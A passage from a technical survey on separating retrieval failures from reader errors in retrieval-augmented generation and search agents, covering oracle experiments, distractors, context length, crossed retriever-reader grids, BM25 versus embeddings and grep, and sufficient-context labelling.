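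For the two Gemini models, the oracle gap mostly reflects reader errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 even when all the evidence was in the prompt, and these losses made up 83–88% of their oracle gaps. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A developer who had only the oracle and ordinary scores would have tried to improve a retriever that was already finding most of the pages.

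How much a distractor affects accuracy depends heavily on its type. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) found that passages related to the question but without the answer reduced accuracy, while random passages did not. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites the same paper for the finding that some off-topic documents can even help.

In their 2025 paper, Cuconasu and colleagues measured how distracting each passage is. They asked the reader to answer from that passage alone, or to say that it contained no answer:

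distracting effect = 1 − p(no response | question, passage)

A passage without the answer scores close to 1 if the reader almost always answers from it anyway. Adding one passage with a score above 0.8 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 5 to 8 points, depending on where it and the relevant passage were placed. With embedding-based retrieval, more than 60% of the questions had at least one such passage in the top ten results, and the retrievers that found more of the relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. A better retriever can therefore cause new reader errors while it removes retrieval misses.

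Adding distractors also makes the prompt longer, so experiments need to separate the two effects. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) proposes comparing two 20-passage prompts. One contains the evidence and the 19 distractors that BM25 ranks highest. The other keeps the evidence and four of those distractors but takes the remaining 15 from far down the ranking. If the reader does better with the second prompt, length alone cannot explain the errors. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) fixes prompt length, varies the proportion of hard distractors, and reports that the harm is not proportional to their share.

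Long prompts can lower accuracy even without distractors, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with filler text in between. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice problems fell by 24.2%, even though in a separate test it could recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 problems.

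Larger models gave uneven results when the filler was only blank space. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and 1 point on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini gained about 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the evidence and then answer from a new, short prompt, which improved GPT-4o's results on a long-context test by up to 4%.

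Longer inputs remain harder for newer models. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test with very long documents, every model that read the documents directly did worse as they grew longer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But longer documents also contain more irrelevant pages, so this is not a measure of length alone. The losses can be small. In the table from Sourati and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points lower with the whole document than with the evidence pages, and GPT-6 Astra 4.8 points lower. (Both read long documents in batches and then combined their findings, which probably helped.)

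**Position.** Researchers test the effect of order by keeping the documents the same and moving the one with the answer. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) made this test well known. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. They repeated the test with newer models, placing the document with the answer at five different positions among 20 documents. The largest difference between positions in English was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. With 500 questions per language, 2.1 points is about ten questions, which could easily be chance. The accuracy of DeepSeek's models barely changed with position when they reasoned at length before answering.

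The other 19 documents in that test were random, which made it easier than reading real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues tested position using passages returned by a retriever. They arranged the top five in several ways, including orders that put the passages most likely to contain evidence where the reader uses them best. No order did significantly better than a random one for any of the four models. They argue that this is because distractors also tend to rank highly, so the best positions strengthen their effect too. For strong current models, position is a minor source of reader error, and a developer would gain more by removing hard distractors than by rearranging the passages.

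### Incomplete labels and answers from memory

Incomplete labels can distort the results in two ways. If the labelled documents lack a necessary fact, an error caused by a missing document is counted against the reader, as probably happened in Pandey's study. If the labelled documents contain every necessary fact but other documents contain the same facts, the retriever's score is too low. *CORE* (2026) describes a version of BrowseComp-Plus with a different collection, in which many documents state the same facts. Every system tested on this version had answer accuracy well above its recall of the labelled evidence. *AtlasNav* (2026) reports one BrowseComp-Plus case in which an agent reached only some of the labelled documents but found all the decisive facts and answered correctly.

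Unlabelled duplicates distort recall more than they distort the oracle gap. The gap is calculated from answers, so an agent gets full credit for a right answer even if it came from an unlabelled document. The oracle score is also sound as long as the labelled documents are enough to answer the question.

A high oracle score can also come partly from memory, so the experiment needs a control without documents. In that control, GPT-4.1 answered 3.86% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, so memory alone could account for at most about 4% of its correct answers with oracle context. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of the FRAMES questions correctly without documents and 72.9% with the oracle articles, so memory alone could account for up to 56% of its correct answers (40.8 / 72.9). The articles clearly helped, but its oracle score is weak evidence that it can read.

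*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) used a better control for search agents. It removed all the labelled evidence from the BrowseComp-Plus index and left the distractors, so an agent could search as usual but could not find those documents. A right answer must then come from memory, a guess or evidence that nobody labelled.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested four open models on BrowseComp-Plus. To control for memory, they gave each model only questions it had answered wrongly without documents. They supplied up to 3,000 words of excerpts from the evidence documents, including the text of the answer. Three models got about 94% to 96% right, and Nvidia's Nemotron got 73%.

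As a control, they replaced the evidence with passages of similar length on related subjects. In this comparison, the prompt also included the model's earlier wrong answer as a tentative guess. Accuracy was 69 to 96 points higher with the evidence than with the control passages, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that the right answers came from the content of the documents rather than from memory or a second attempt.

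In the same experiment, the reader's error rate depended heavily on the rest of the conversation. When the earlier wrong answer appeared as a confident statement by the model, Nemotron's accuracy with the evidence fell from 73% to 57%. When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, it fell to 40%. For gpt-oss-120B, insistence lowered accuracy from 95% to 82%, and on the questions it no longer answered correctly, the model abstained more often than it repeated the user's claim.

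### When the reader can keep searching

A search agent can find the right document without its text ever reaching the model. Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the agent's first search results. The agent saw the page's title and a 500-character preview, and had to choose whether to open it. Nemotron and another open model, Qwen3.5, opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of the runs. All of these searches would count as successes under a measure of recall.

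They also put the decisive passage directly into the prompt and left the search tool available. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs, about as often as it did with the same passages and no search tool. Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 52 runs, compared with 93 of 104 without the tool. In 19 runs it searched until it reached the 20-round limit and returned no answer, although the passage was already in its prompt. The sample is small. A strict scorer also rejected a few of Nemotron's right answers because of their formatting, but accepting them raises its total only to 25. In an oracle test without the search tool, Nemotron would have appeared to be a good reader of these passages, and its most common failure as an agent would have gone undetected.

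## Swapping one component at a time

Oracle documents simulate a perfect retriever, which is not available in practice. To compare real components, researchers replace either the retriever or the reader, keep the other fixed, and measure how much accuracy changes. In a crossed design, they test every retriever with every reader on the same document collection and questions, which also shows whether a better retriever helps all readers equally.

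Chen and colleagues built such a grid for BrowseComp-Plus. Four of its scores are enough to show how the method works:

| Reader | BM25 | Largest Qwen3 embedding model | Gain from the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 20.84 |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 14.22 |
| Gain from the reader | 41.32 | 34.70 | |

Between the weakest pair and the strongest, accuracy rises by 55.54 points. The retriever's share of that rise depends on the order of the upgrades. A developer who replaces BM25 first gains 20.84 points, then another 34.70 from switching to GPT-5. A developer who switches to GPT-5 first gains 41.32 points, which leaves 14.22 for the retriever. Averaging over the two orders gives

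retriever: (20.84 + 14.22) / 2 = 17.53 points

reader: (41.32 + 34.70) / 2 = 38.01 points

The two shares add up to 55.54 points. This average is the Shapley value, a convention from game theory for dividing credit for a joint gain. It is a poor forecast of what a particular developer would gain from the better retriever, because that depends on the model. A developer who already uses GPT-5 can expect about 14 points, and one who uses GPT-4.1 about 21.

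### Why no single split exists

The better retriever adds 6.62 fewer points for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it would be zero if the retriever and reader acted independently. It probably arises because GPT-5, even with BM25, can answer many of the questions for which GPT-4.1 needs the better retriever.

Some interaction is almost unavoidable. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, derive a formula for short factual questions that a reader answers after a single search:

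chance of a wrong answer = (1 − r) × (h + e) + r × (1 − g × h)

Here r is the chance that the retrieved text lacks the answer, and h is the chance that the reader gives an answer that is not in the text. The value of h can differ between the two halves of the formula because it depends on the text. When the text contains the right answer, e is the chance that the reader picks out something else from it. The last term, g, is the chance that an answer from outside the text is right when the text lacks the right answer.

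The value of a better retriever depends on the reader, because r multiplies the reader's error rates. Suppose a new retriever lowers r from 60% to 40%. A reader that is wrong 10% of the time when the text has the answer and 90% of the time when it doesn't will gain 0.2 × 80 = 16 points. Poor reading reduces this gain. If the reader misreads half of the good texts, it gains only 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Good memory also reduces the gain. A reader that still misreads only 10% of the good texts, but knows enough to be wrong only 50% of the time without the answer in the text, also gains 8 points.

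The BrowseComp-Plus grid fits this pattern. Replacing BM25 with the Qwen3 retriever added 6.9 points for Qwen3-32B, which searched too rarely for any retriever to help it much. The same change added 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 14.2 each for o3 and GPT-5, the two models that answered the most questions correctly without searching.

Which model the better retriever helped more depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 gained more points, but the better retriever removed a larger share of GPT-5's errors (32%, versus 24% for GPT-4.1).

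The choice of models matters even more. When o3 replaces GPT-4.1 as the weaker reader, the better retriever adds 14.2 points with either reader and GPT-5 adds 6.6 points with either retriever, so the interaction disappears. The retriever then accounts for about two thirds of the total gain instead of one third. Whether the reader appears to matter more than the retriever therefore depends partly on how much better one chosen reader is than the other.

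Total scores also don't show how many individual answers a swap changes. Li and colleagues kept the reader fixed and supplied text from 15 retrievers, which differed in their source (Google, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, or background text written by the model itself) and in how they selected or shortened the text. On average, switching to a different retriever corrected more than 16% of the reader's wrong answers. With ChatGPT as the reader, the best retriever scored 62.2% on Natural Questions and the worst 54.0%, but ChatGPT answered 26% of the questions it got wrong with the best retriever correctly when given text from the worst. Over the 500 questions, switching from the best retriever to the worst would correct about 49 answers and spoil about 90, but the total number of correct answers would fall by only 41.

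Part of this churn comes from the reader. Two of the retrievers supplied largely the same text, but ChatGPT picked the wrong item from it on different questions. Between 27% and 31% of such errors with one retriever did not occur with the other, even though both texts contained the answer. These readers date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, a small difference between two retrievers can reflect the reader's sensitivity to wording and order as much as search quality.

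### When the reader writes the queries

Because a search agent writes its own queries, swapping the reader also changes what the retriever finds. Over whole runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the agents retrieved these shares of the evidence documents:

| Reader | Recall with BM25 | Recall with the Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.42% | 36.89% |
| GPT-5 | 61.70% | 78.98% |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 while keeping BM25 raised recall by 45 points, whereas replacing BM25 while keeping GPT-4.1 raised it by only 20. In this grid, the reader therefore had a larger effect on recall than the retriever did, even though recall is supposed to measure the retriever. GPT-5 searched a little more than twice as often as GPT-4.1 and found nearly four times as much of the evidence, which suggests that it also wrote better queries.

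The 38 points credited to the reader therefore reflect both searching and reading. A researcher could separate the two by giving GPT-4.1 the documents that GPT-5 found. GPT-4.1 would probably do well, since it scored 93.49% with oracle context. In the same grid, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B had similar recall with the Qwen3 model (50.8% and 52.6% of the evidence), but gpt-oss answered 42.9% of the questions correctly and Opus 4 only 36.1%. Most of that difference must come from something other than the amount of evidence found, such as reading, reasoning or which documents each agent found.

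The alternative is to score the retrievers on fixed queries. Chen and colleagues did this by submitting each complete question as a single query. BM25 placed 4.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results, and the Qwen3 model placed 47.7%. When GPT-5 wrote the queries, BM25 found more than three quarters as much evidence as the Qwen3 model did. The number of documents hardly explains BM25's improvement, because GPT-5 made about 23 searches with BM25, each returning five documents. It therefore saw at most about 116 documents, which included 61.7% of the evidence.

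Keeping the queries fixed isolates the retriever's effect. But an agent would rarely submit a full BrowseComp question as a single query, so a ranking of retrievers on such queries may be weak evidence of how they compare when an agent uses them.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, offer an explanation for why BM25 catches up. They tested retrievers on finding the source files that a programmer would edit to make a described change. A language model used each description to suggest function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain, and the team added these words to the query. On descriptions from an established benchmark, this raised BM25's nDCG at 10 from 0.498 to 0.613, above the embedding model's 0.532. The same words helped the embedding model much less, because it depends less on exact matches. An agent does something similar whenever it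 guesses a name and searches for it.

This also lets the language model's memory influence the search. Xue and colleagues note that the model may have known the projects from training. The file that memory leads to is real evidence, but a weaker model with the same retriever might never have found it.

### The dispute over the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues argue that retrieval is still pivotal for search agents, in response to some retrieval researchers who had suggested since 2022 that a weak retriever may be enough once language models become strong. In their grid of retrievers and readers, a better retriever raised every reader's accuracy and usually saved the commercial models one to three searches per question. It could also make up for a weaker reader. With the Qwen3 retriever, o3 scored 63.49%, above GPT-5 with BM25. Two other lines of work put more weight on the reader.

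*RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of passages in the prompt from 1 to 50. It paired eight readers with two retrievers, BM25 and ColBERT (a neural retriever that compares texts word by word). On Wikipedia questions with ColBERT, the readers fell into two groups. GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan models improved up to ten or more passages and then levelled off. The Llama models and Claude Haiku peaked below five passages and then got steadily worse. Claude Haiku accepted the longest prompts, at 200,000 tokens, so lack of room did not cause the decline.

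Retrieval misses can't explain the decline either. On Natural Questions, Hsia and colleagues looked separately at cases where the prompt included at least one passage that annotators had marked as evidence. Claude Haiku still did worse with five passages than with none. The version of *RAGGED* published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 concludes that whether more documents help depends largely on how robust the reader is to noise. Changing the retriever, the reranker or the prompt changed the scores but not the pattern.

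This claim is narrower than saying the reader is the bottleneck. A reader that gets worse after five passages may gain more than others from a retriever that puts the right passage first. The retriever also mattered in unexpected ways. On Wikipedia questions, ColBERT found far more of the evidence than BM25, but this improved answers much more when a question needed one passage than when it needed several. On biomedical questions, ColBERT found only slightly more, but the readers' answers improved by a larger margin.

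The readers in this study are also old. As the previous section showed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lose only a few points when irrelevant pages surround the evidence. The study's general warning has held up better than its curves. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, across 56 controlled runs, broader retrieval covered more of the needed information but did not necessarily improve the answers.

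### BM25 with stronger readers

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) challenge the case for better retrievers more directly in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*. They built a search agent, Pi-Serini, that retrieves only with BM25, and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with nine readers. With GPT-5.5 as the reader, it answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, more than any of the embedding-based agents in their comparison.

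Pi-Serini gives the reader three tools. The first runs a query, stores a ranking of up to 1,000 documents and displays excerpts from the top five. The second displays excerpts from further down the stored ranking, and the third opens a document. Each question has a 300-second limit. After 210 seconds, the program blocks the tools and prompts the reader to answer.

The program records four sets of documents. A document is surfaced if it appears anywhere in a stored ranking, previewed if the model received an excerpt, opened if the model read it with the third tool, and cited if the final answer refers to it. The table gives the share of evidence documents in each set, combining opened and cited documents.

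| Reader | Surfaced | Previewed | Opened or cited | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.7% | 73.6% | 58.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 62.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 54.8% |

For GPT-5.5, surfaced recall is 21 points higher than previewed recall. The gap comes from evidence that appeared somewhere in BM25's results but never reached the model, even as an excerpt. Hsu and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the problem has shifted from finding evidence to recognizing it and making room for it in the prompt.

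Surfaced recall is a very generous measure because it counts an evidence document even at rank 800, and no agent is likely to page that far. One search can surface 1,000 documents, about 1% of the collection, so the 13.5 searches GPT-5.5 made per question could cover up to 13% of it. In a test with GPT-5.4, increasing the ranking depth from 5 to 1,000 raised surfaced recall from 70.5% to 95.8%, while previewed recall peaked at 74.7% with a depth of 50. Much of the gap between surfaced and previewed recall is therefore still a ranking problem, because a better retriever would put more of the evidence where the model looks.

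The reader clearly matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 surfaced almost the same share of the evidence, but their accuracy differed by 28 points. Claude Opus 4.7 previewed less evidence than Haiku, yet its accuracy was 15 points higher. Where GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7, Hsu and colleagues found that Opus often kept searching for more about a weak candidate, while GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and go back to the clues in the question. The same model searches and reads in this agent, so a bad guess while reading leads to bad queries.

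The GPT-5 results allow the closest comparison with the original grid. Hsu and colleagues first regraded the older answers, because their judge, GPT-5.3 Codex, gives scores 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than the GPT-4.1 judge in the original paper. Under the new judge, GPT-5 scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the Qwen3 embedding model in the original agent, and 74.6% with BM25 in Pi-Serini. With the same reader and ranking method, changing how the agent used BM25 added 16.3 points, slightly more than the 14.7 points from replacing BM25 with embeddings.

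GPT-5 gained those 16.3 points while reaching about the same share of the evidence as before, with half as many searches. The original agent displayed every document it retrieved, so its recall of 61.7% is best compared with Pi-Serini's previewed recall of 62.7%. The gain most likely came from letting GPT-5 open documents, which it did about four times per question, instead of showing it only their first 512 tokens. But the time limit, the prompt and the BM25 settings also changed, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

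Hsu and colleagues tested the BM25 settings separately, on 100 questions with GPT-5.4. With the software's default constants, k = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the agent got 64% right. With k = 25 and b = 1, it got 82% right, and previewed recall rose from 50.7% to 70.4%.

The new constants suit long documents. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one under the default k, and 7.4 times as much when k is 25. The higher k helps distinguish a long page about a person from a long page that mentions the person once. Setting b to 1 fully adjusts the counts for length, so a page does not rank highly just because it is long.

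The size of the gain is uncertain, because on 100 questions a difference of 18 points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Hsu and colleagues also chose the constants using questions from the same benchmark, which favours the tuned version. The 100 questions were probably easier than average, since GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% on all 830 with the tuned settings. Even so, an effect this large means many comparisons between BM25 and embeddings may partly reflect bad settings.

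Hsu and colleagues conclude that poor settings and shallow rankings, rather than word matching itself, were the main reasons for BM25's low scores in earlier tests. Their results support this for BrowseComp-Plus, but they did not run the Qwen3 embedding model inside Pi-Serini, so one cell of the crossed design is missing. Embeddings might also gain from a deeper ranking and a tool for opening documents, and might still beat BM25. GPT-5.5's score of 83.1% shows that a strong reader can do very well with BM25, but a better retriever might still raise it.

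The two sides also separate the components differently. When Chen and colleagues swap retrievers, they change the ranking method and keep the five results and 512 tokens fixed. Hsu and colleagues keep the ranking method and change its constants, its depth and the reader's access to the text. A developer who wants to know what to fix should treat each of these as a separate part, because opening whole documents takes much less work than replacing an index.

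### Searching with grep

Some 2026 studies remove the ranking by using grep, a standard command that lists every line of a file containing a given word or pattern. It needs no index, but it doesn't sort the matches by relevance. Coding agents have long used it to search software projects, and several teams have now tested it on ordinary documents.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let agents search the BrowseComp-Plus files with grep and other command-line tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with the Qwen3 embedding model and 80.0% with the command-line tools. With the command-line tools, however, it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own prompts and way of managing long sessions, so the swap changed more than the search tool.

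The team also tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on 100 questions with a much simpler agent for the shell. "Gold" documents are the evidence documents that contain the answer itself.

| Search tool | Found at least one gold document | Average share of gold documents found | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63% | 42.8% | 32% |
| Qwen3 embedding model | 74% | 56.7% | 45% |
| grep and file reading | not given | not given | 61% |
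| Full shell | 70% | 28.0% | 73% |

With the full shell, the model found half as many gold documents as with embeddings but answered far more questions correctly. One good document was often enough if the model could search inside it for a name or a date and use what it found in the next search.

The results for Sonnet 4.6 support the same conclusion. With the shell, it correctly answered 176 questions that it missed with embeddings, and the reverse was true for 76. In 59 of the 176, the embedding-based search had already returned every gold document. Under the usual rule, these would count as reader errors, but the same reader got them right with a different tool. Some of the 59 will be due to chance, as the 76 reversals suggest. In others, the agent may have received the document without the passage it needed. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, none of the gold documents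 had the answer in its first 512 tokens.

Grep's advantage shrinks as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated web pages, Claude Code's accuracy fell by 13.6 points on a sample of 100 questions, and it made 87 tool calls per question instead of 39. At 400,000 documents, which is smaller than many company archives, accuracy fell to 37.5%. An index avoids much of this problem.

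The software surrounding the model and the search tool can matter a lot. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding-based search on 116 questions about long conversations, using five models in several harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool calls and build its prompts. In the first experiment, when the results went straight into the prompt, grep beat embeddings in all ten pairings of model and harness, by between 1.7 and 23.3 points. When the tool wrote its results to a file that the model had to open, embeddings won in five of the ten. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search itself had not changed.

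These questions favour grep, because the answers are often exact dates or phrases from the conversation. In the team's own harness, Chronos, every run also began with 15 results from the embedding-based search, so the "grep" scores there did not come from grep alone. A bigger concern is that the paper's two experiments disagree. Both include Claude Opus 4.6 with the full chat history and results in the prompt:

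| Harness and experiment | grep | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, first | 93.1% | 83.6% |
| Chronos, second | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Code, first | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code, second | 94.0% | 72.4% |

The setups appear to be the same, yet the winner in Chronos changes between experiments, and Claude Code's score with grep rises by 17 points. Since scores can move this much, the study is weak evidence for grep over embeddings and more strongly supports using repeated runs to compare search tools.

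*GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid, combining five ways of using retrieved text with three retrievers. Every combination used the same 9-billion-parameter reader and was tested on eight sets of questions. The paper also trained a version of the reader to search with shell commands. That version had the best average score, 0.523, against 0.495 for the strongest index-based agent, which used Qwen3 embeddings, but it did significantly worse on PopQA, the set about subjects of varying fame. The shell command grep misses a name if the document spells it with an accent and the query doesn't, and it returns matches in file order, so a passing mention can come before the main article.

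This comparison also changed more than the search tool. Before its main training, the grep version learned from 10,000 example searches that a larger model built with access to the answers. Without those examples, it averaged 0.324, far below the index-based agent.

In the same grid, the ranking of BM25 and embeddings reverses between benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, the strongest index-based agent scored 26.6% with BM25 and 19.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model. On PopQA, the same agent scored 0.42 with BM25 and 0.51 with the embeddings. In the grid by Chen and colleagues, embeddings beat BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus for every reader, including two that used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A retriever's rank can thus depend on the questions and, even on a single collection, on the agent that uses it.

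Xue and colleagues trace much of the apparent lead of embeddings in code search to how researchers set up the test. On the benchmark descriptions, their embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 in nDCG when both scored files in 1,000-character pieces. Embedding models need such pieces because they cut off long inputs, but BM25 works better on whole files, and the lead fell to 0.034 when BM25 used them. The lead grew to 0.165 when the team also counted edited test files as relevant, since embeddings tend to rank test files highly. On messier descriptions written by programmers, embeddings still led whole-file BM25 by 0.059 to 0.125.

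When the same team let coding agents call the search tools themselves on 96 tasks, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of tool. The team also tried to predict which retriever would do better on a given query, but neither trained classifiers nor language-model judges succeeded. Merging the two retrievers' rankings by a fixed rule beat either retriever alone, and the merged ranking kept its advantage on 539 queries the team had set aside for a single final test.

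## Sorting answers by whether the retrieved text was enough

Oracle experiments and component swaps require rerunning the system under new conditions. A developer can also separate retrieval misses from reader errors by sorting answers the system has already given according to whether the text in the prompt was enough to answer the question. The result depends heavily on what "enough" means and on who or what applies the label.

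### What counts as enough

Joren and colleagues define context as all the text supplied with a question. The context is sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that text. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is very relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

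Text can contain the words of the answer and still not be sufficient to answer the question, as was probably true of many of Pandey's oracle passages. The paragraph with George Harrison's dates, however, is sufficient for a question about his age, even though it doesn't state his age.

Entailment tests whether a text supports a particular answer known in advance. Sufficiency only requires that the text support some answer of the right kind, so a developer can check it on live questions that have no reference answer. The supported answer may be false. For example, the archive page with the typo is sufficient for the bridge question but does not entail the true date. The two tests can also disagree when two people share a name and the text describes the wrong one.

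Joren and colleagues expect a reader to chain up to four steps of reasoning, but not to assume links that the text leaves out. For the question of where Bob was born, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient context. Adding that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York makes it sufficient.

Retrieved text can be sufficient even when the question is ambiguous. If the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the text is sufficient because it has an answer for whichever Mia the user means. Ambiguity in the text itself can make it insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train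 from Paris to Marseille, which indicates the Paris in France.

### A language model as the judge

Labelling every context by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro do it. Their prompt includes one worked example and tells the model to list the smaller questions a reader would need to settle, including any arithmetic, and to answer each one. The model then outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is insufficient.

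To test this judge, people labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases, in which even the insufficient contexts often mentioned a person or thing from the question. The paper reports each method's accuracy, precision and recall, and the table's error counts are calculated from them.

| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Sufficient contexts missed | Insufficient contexts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
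| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | no | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a smaller judge model | no | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | no | 87.0% | 8 | 7 |
| Entailment model | yes | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| String matching | yes | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

The entailment model rarely labeled insufficient contexts as sufficient, but it labeled many sufficient ones as insufficient, as one would expect from a test tied to a single answer. The best judge's score of 93% has a margin of error of about 5 points because there were only 115 cases.

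String matching takes very little compute and can still be informative. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) used it on HotpotQA with a small reader and a limit of 160 tokens of evidence. The reader's F1 score averaged 0.596 when the prompt contained the answer's text and 0.123 when it did not. Even when the retriever had found all the needed documents, trimming them to fit the limit removed the answer's text in 27% of cases. A judge should therefore label the text the reader received rather than the documents the retriever returned.

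### Splitting the accuracy

Let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, a₁ the reader's accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Each right answer belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so

accuracy = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀

The errors split in the same way:

error rate = s × (1 − a₁) + (1 − s) × (1 − a₀)

Two invented systems show why the split matters.

| | System A | System B |
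|---|---|---|
| Sufficient contexts | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy on sufficient contexts | 90% | 64% |
| Accuracy on insufficient contexts | 30% | 24% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Errors with sufficient context | 5 points | 32.4 points |
| Errors with insufficient context | 35 points | 7.6 points |

In system A, 87.5% of the errors follow insufficient context. If every context became sufficient and accuracy with sufficient context (a₁) stayed the same, A's accuracy would rise to 90%. A reader that made no mistakes with sufficient context would raise it only to 65%. In system B, 81% of the errors are reader errors. The same improvement in context would raise B's accuracy only to 64%, while the improved reader would raise it to 92.4%.

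The forecast for better retrieval is probably optimistic. Questions with sufficient context tend to be easier, because famous subjects are easier both to search for and to recall. If a better retriever supplied the missing text for the harder questions, the reader might still answer them less accurately than the easy ones. Sorting describes the errors a system makes now, so measuring the effect of a change still requires an oracle experiment or a swap.

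The formula also counts abstentions as errors and attributes every failure on insufficient context to the search. If system A's reader abstained whenever the retrieved text was insufficient, it would give no false answers in those cases, but its accuracy would fall to 45%. A single label per context is also too coarse for long answers, so some researchers label individual claims or the stage at which each error arose.

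### What the sorting found

The Gemini judge labelled 55.4% of the Musique contexts insufficient. The table shows how often four models answered correctly in each group. A second model judged correctness by comparing their answers with the reference answers.

| Model | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
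| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

For Gemini on Musique, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.446 × 83.4 + 0.554 × 49.5 = 64.6%. By these labels, the context was insufficient for 79% of its failures and 42% of its correct answers. Joren and colleagues report that the strongest models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context.

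Rashtchian and Juan also report that models often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. In their tests, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no documents and 66.1% when given insufficient context. Part of this rise may come from a difference in the questions, because the first figure appears to cover all of them and the second only those whose context was insufficient.

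Among the 115 hand-labelled cases, the five models tested answered correctly only 8–23% of the time when people had judged the context insufficient, far below the 35–62% found when a model judged it insufficient. They gave a false answer 15–40% of the time and abstained 50–73% of the time. The hand-labelled questions came from different sets and may have been harder to answer from memory. Errors by the model judge could also explain part of the gap, since some right answers may have come from sufficient context that it mislabelled as insufficient.

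### Right answers without enough text

Joren and colleagues examined correct answers that models gave when the retrieved context was insufficient. They found eight kinds of case but do not say how common each is.

Some correct answers are lucky guesses. A reader that guesses has a 50% chance of being right about whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, or which of two bands has more members. When a question is ambiguous, the reader may happen to pick the meaning the question's writer intended. For example, one question asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film without specifying which.

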